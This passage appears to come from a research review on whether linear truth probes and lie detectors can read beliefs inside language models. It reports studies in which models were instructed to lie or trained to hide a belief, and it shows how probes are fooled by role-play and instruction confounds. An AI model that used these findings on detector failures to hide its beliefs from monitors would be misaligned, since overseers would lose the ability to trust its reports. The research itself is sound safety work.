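- Use: the network relies on the state to produce its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue, against some critics, that a system trained to predict words could have beliefs, because a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth in some domains. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes how training on prediction could lead a network to track truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a network predicts better if it tracks whether a passage has been accurate so far. The same pressure would favour tracking anything else that goes with reliable writing, such as agreement with educated opinion.

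Evidence on coherence has improved since 2023. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and", though they worked less well on statements joined by "or".

Uniformity is the most disputed condition. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different question sets and found that most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which it calls near-orthogonal. That threshold is loose, since two random directions in a layer with 4,096 units typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore indicate a good deal in common. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a single probe can work well across all the domains it tested and proposes that general and specialized truth directions coexist. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization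 of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but not to other formats.

Probes can also fail because the network lacks the information. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in small language models, a single direction fell further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model couldn't produce grew. In such cases, a researcher's labels poorly reflect what the network has learned, a problem that *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses.

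People are more likely to judge an argument valid if they find its conclusion plausible, and some language models seem to share this bias in both their answers and their internal states. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that the models' internal directions for validity and plausibility had an alignment of 0.53 to 0.64, while the alignment with other concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13.

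### When a character believes something false

Newer tests use role-play to separate truth from what somebody believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements gave both kinds of falsehood similar scores. The direction that separated the two kinds was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003.

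Instructions to play a character changed what the model wrote but hardly changed the probe's scores. The effects of further training varied in depth. The table gives the shift in the probe's score for falsehoods, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. It also shows how often the model maintained a falsehood when challenged and how often it later reasoned from one.

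| Further training | Shift | Stood by it | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Training on the character's whole outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is for training on harmful advice, which involves no historical character but makes models behave badly in many unrelated areas. The 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, and the other two figures in that row cover a wider set of falsehoods. The probe's scores only partly match the model's behaviour. The second and third kinds of training made the model about equally stubborn but changed the scores by very different amounts. Across individual statements, the correlation between the probe's score and whether the model defended the statement was 0.21.

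von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 4 31B. The models had played characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In one comparison, the true answers followed ordinary instructions and the false ones followed instructions to play the character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. In a stricter comparison, both answers followed the same role-play instructions.

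In three further tests, the true answer lacked something that usually accompanies truth. In one, earlier examples made the false answer more likely. In another, the model played someone who privately believed the false answer. In the third, the true answer broke an instruction. For example, the model was told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

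| Training data for the probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | False answer likelier | Character believes it | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same, as replies in a conversation | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies, plus true answers that disobey | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

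All but one of the earlier probes ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that disobeyed them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if a model always complies in the training examples, the true answer and the prescribed one can each be inferred from the other, so no method of fitting a probe can tell them apart.

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its perfect score for disobedient truths is unsurprising because they trained it on such conflicts, but its success with the characters is evidence that a truth-like state persists during role-play. They expect to find more confounds. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but had an AUC of 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-play instructions.

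### When the model itself changes its mind

A model can also treat a falsehood as true without playing a character. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied truth probes to models that had learned false facts from a prompt or from further training. When researchers urged a model to scrutinize its beliefs, the probes' scores fell more for falsehoods from prompts than for those from training. New text can thus shift the state that the probes measure, which follows what the model has learned, whether or not it is true. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the scores of a probe fixed at the start moved with the answer the model kept. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly interprets such probes as measuring a model's own judgement, which helps predict when it will retract an answer.

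*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested whether probes can find a belief that a model hides. When 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters were instructed to lie, lie detectors generally worked better on the more capable models. The probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold a belief and state the opposite. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

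### What a successful probe would establish

Suppose a probe stays accurate under negation, on new topics, during role-play and when instructions favour a false answer. Suppose also that editing the network's activations along the probe's direction changes the network's conclusions. It would then be reasonable to say that the network distinguishes accepted facts from accepted falsehoods fairly generally and uses the distinction. This would meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for belief.

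The evidence distinguishes truth from the beliefs of particular characters much better than it distinguishes truth from present-day human opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues tested false beliefs from the past that educated people today reject. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's ordinary answer agreed with the accepted one. A state that represents what a well-informed person would say now could pass both tests, so they would not rule out a human simulator.

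A stronger test needs cases in which the network has better information than its labellers. Researchers could simulate a world and train a network on two kinds of text, raw measurements and reports from witnesses who share a blind spot. They would fit the probe on questions that the witnesses get right, then apply it to questions that the witnesses get wrong but that the measurements can answer. The probe's output would match the measurements if it is a direct translator and the witnesses' reports if it is a human simulator.

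An easier test would use false statements that differ in how many people believe them today. If a probe's scores rise with the share of believers, even among statements equally likely to appear in text, then the state it reads partly follows human belief. If they don't, the state could still reflect expert opinion, because the training text also includes experts' corrections of popular misconceptions.
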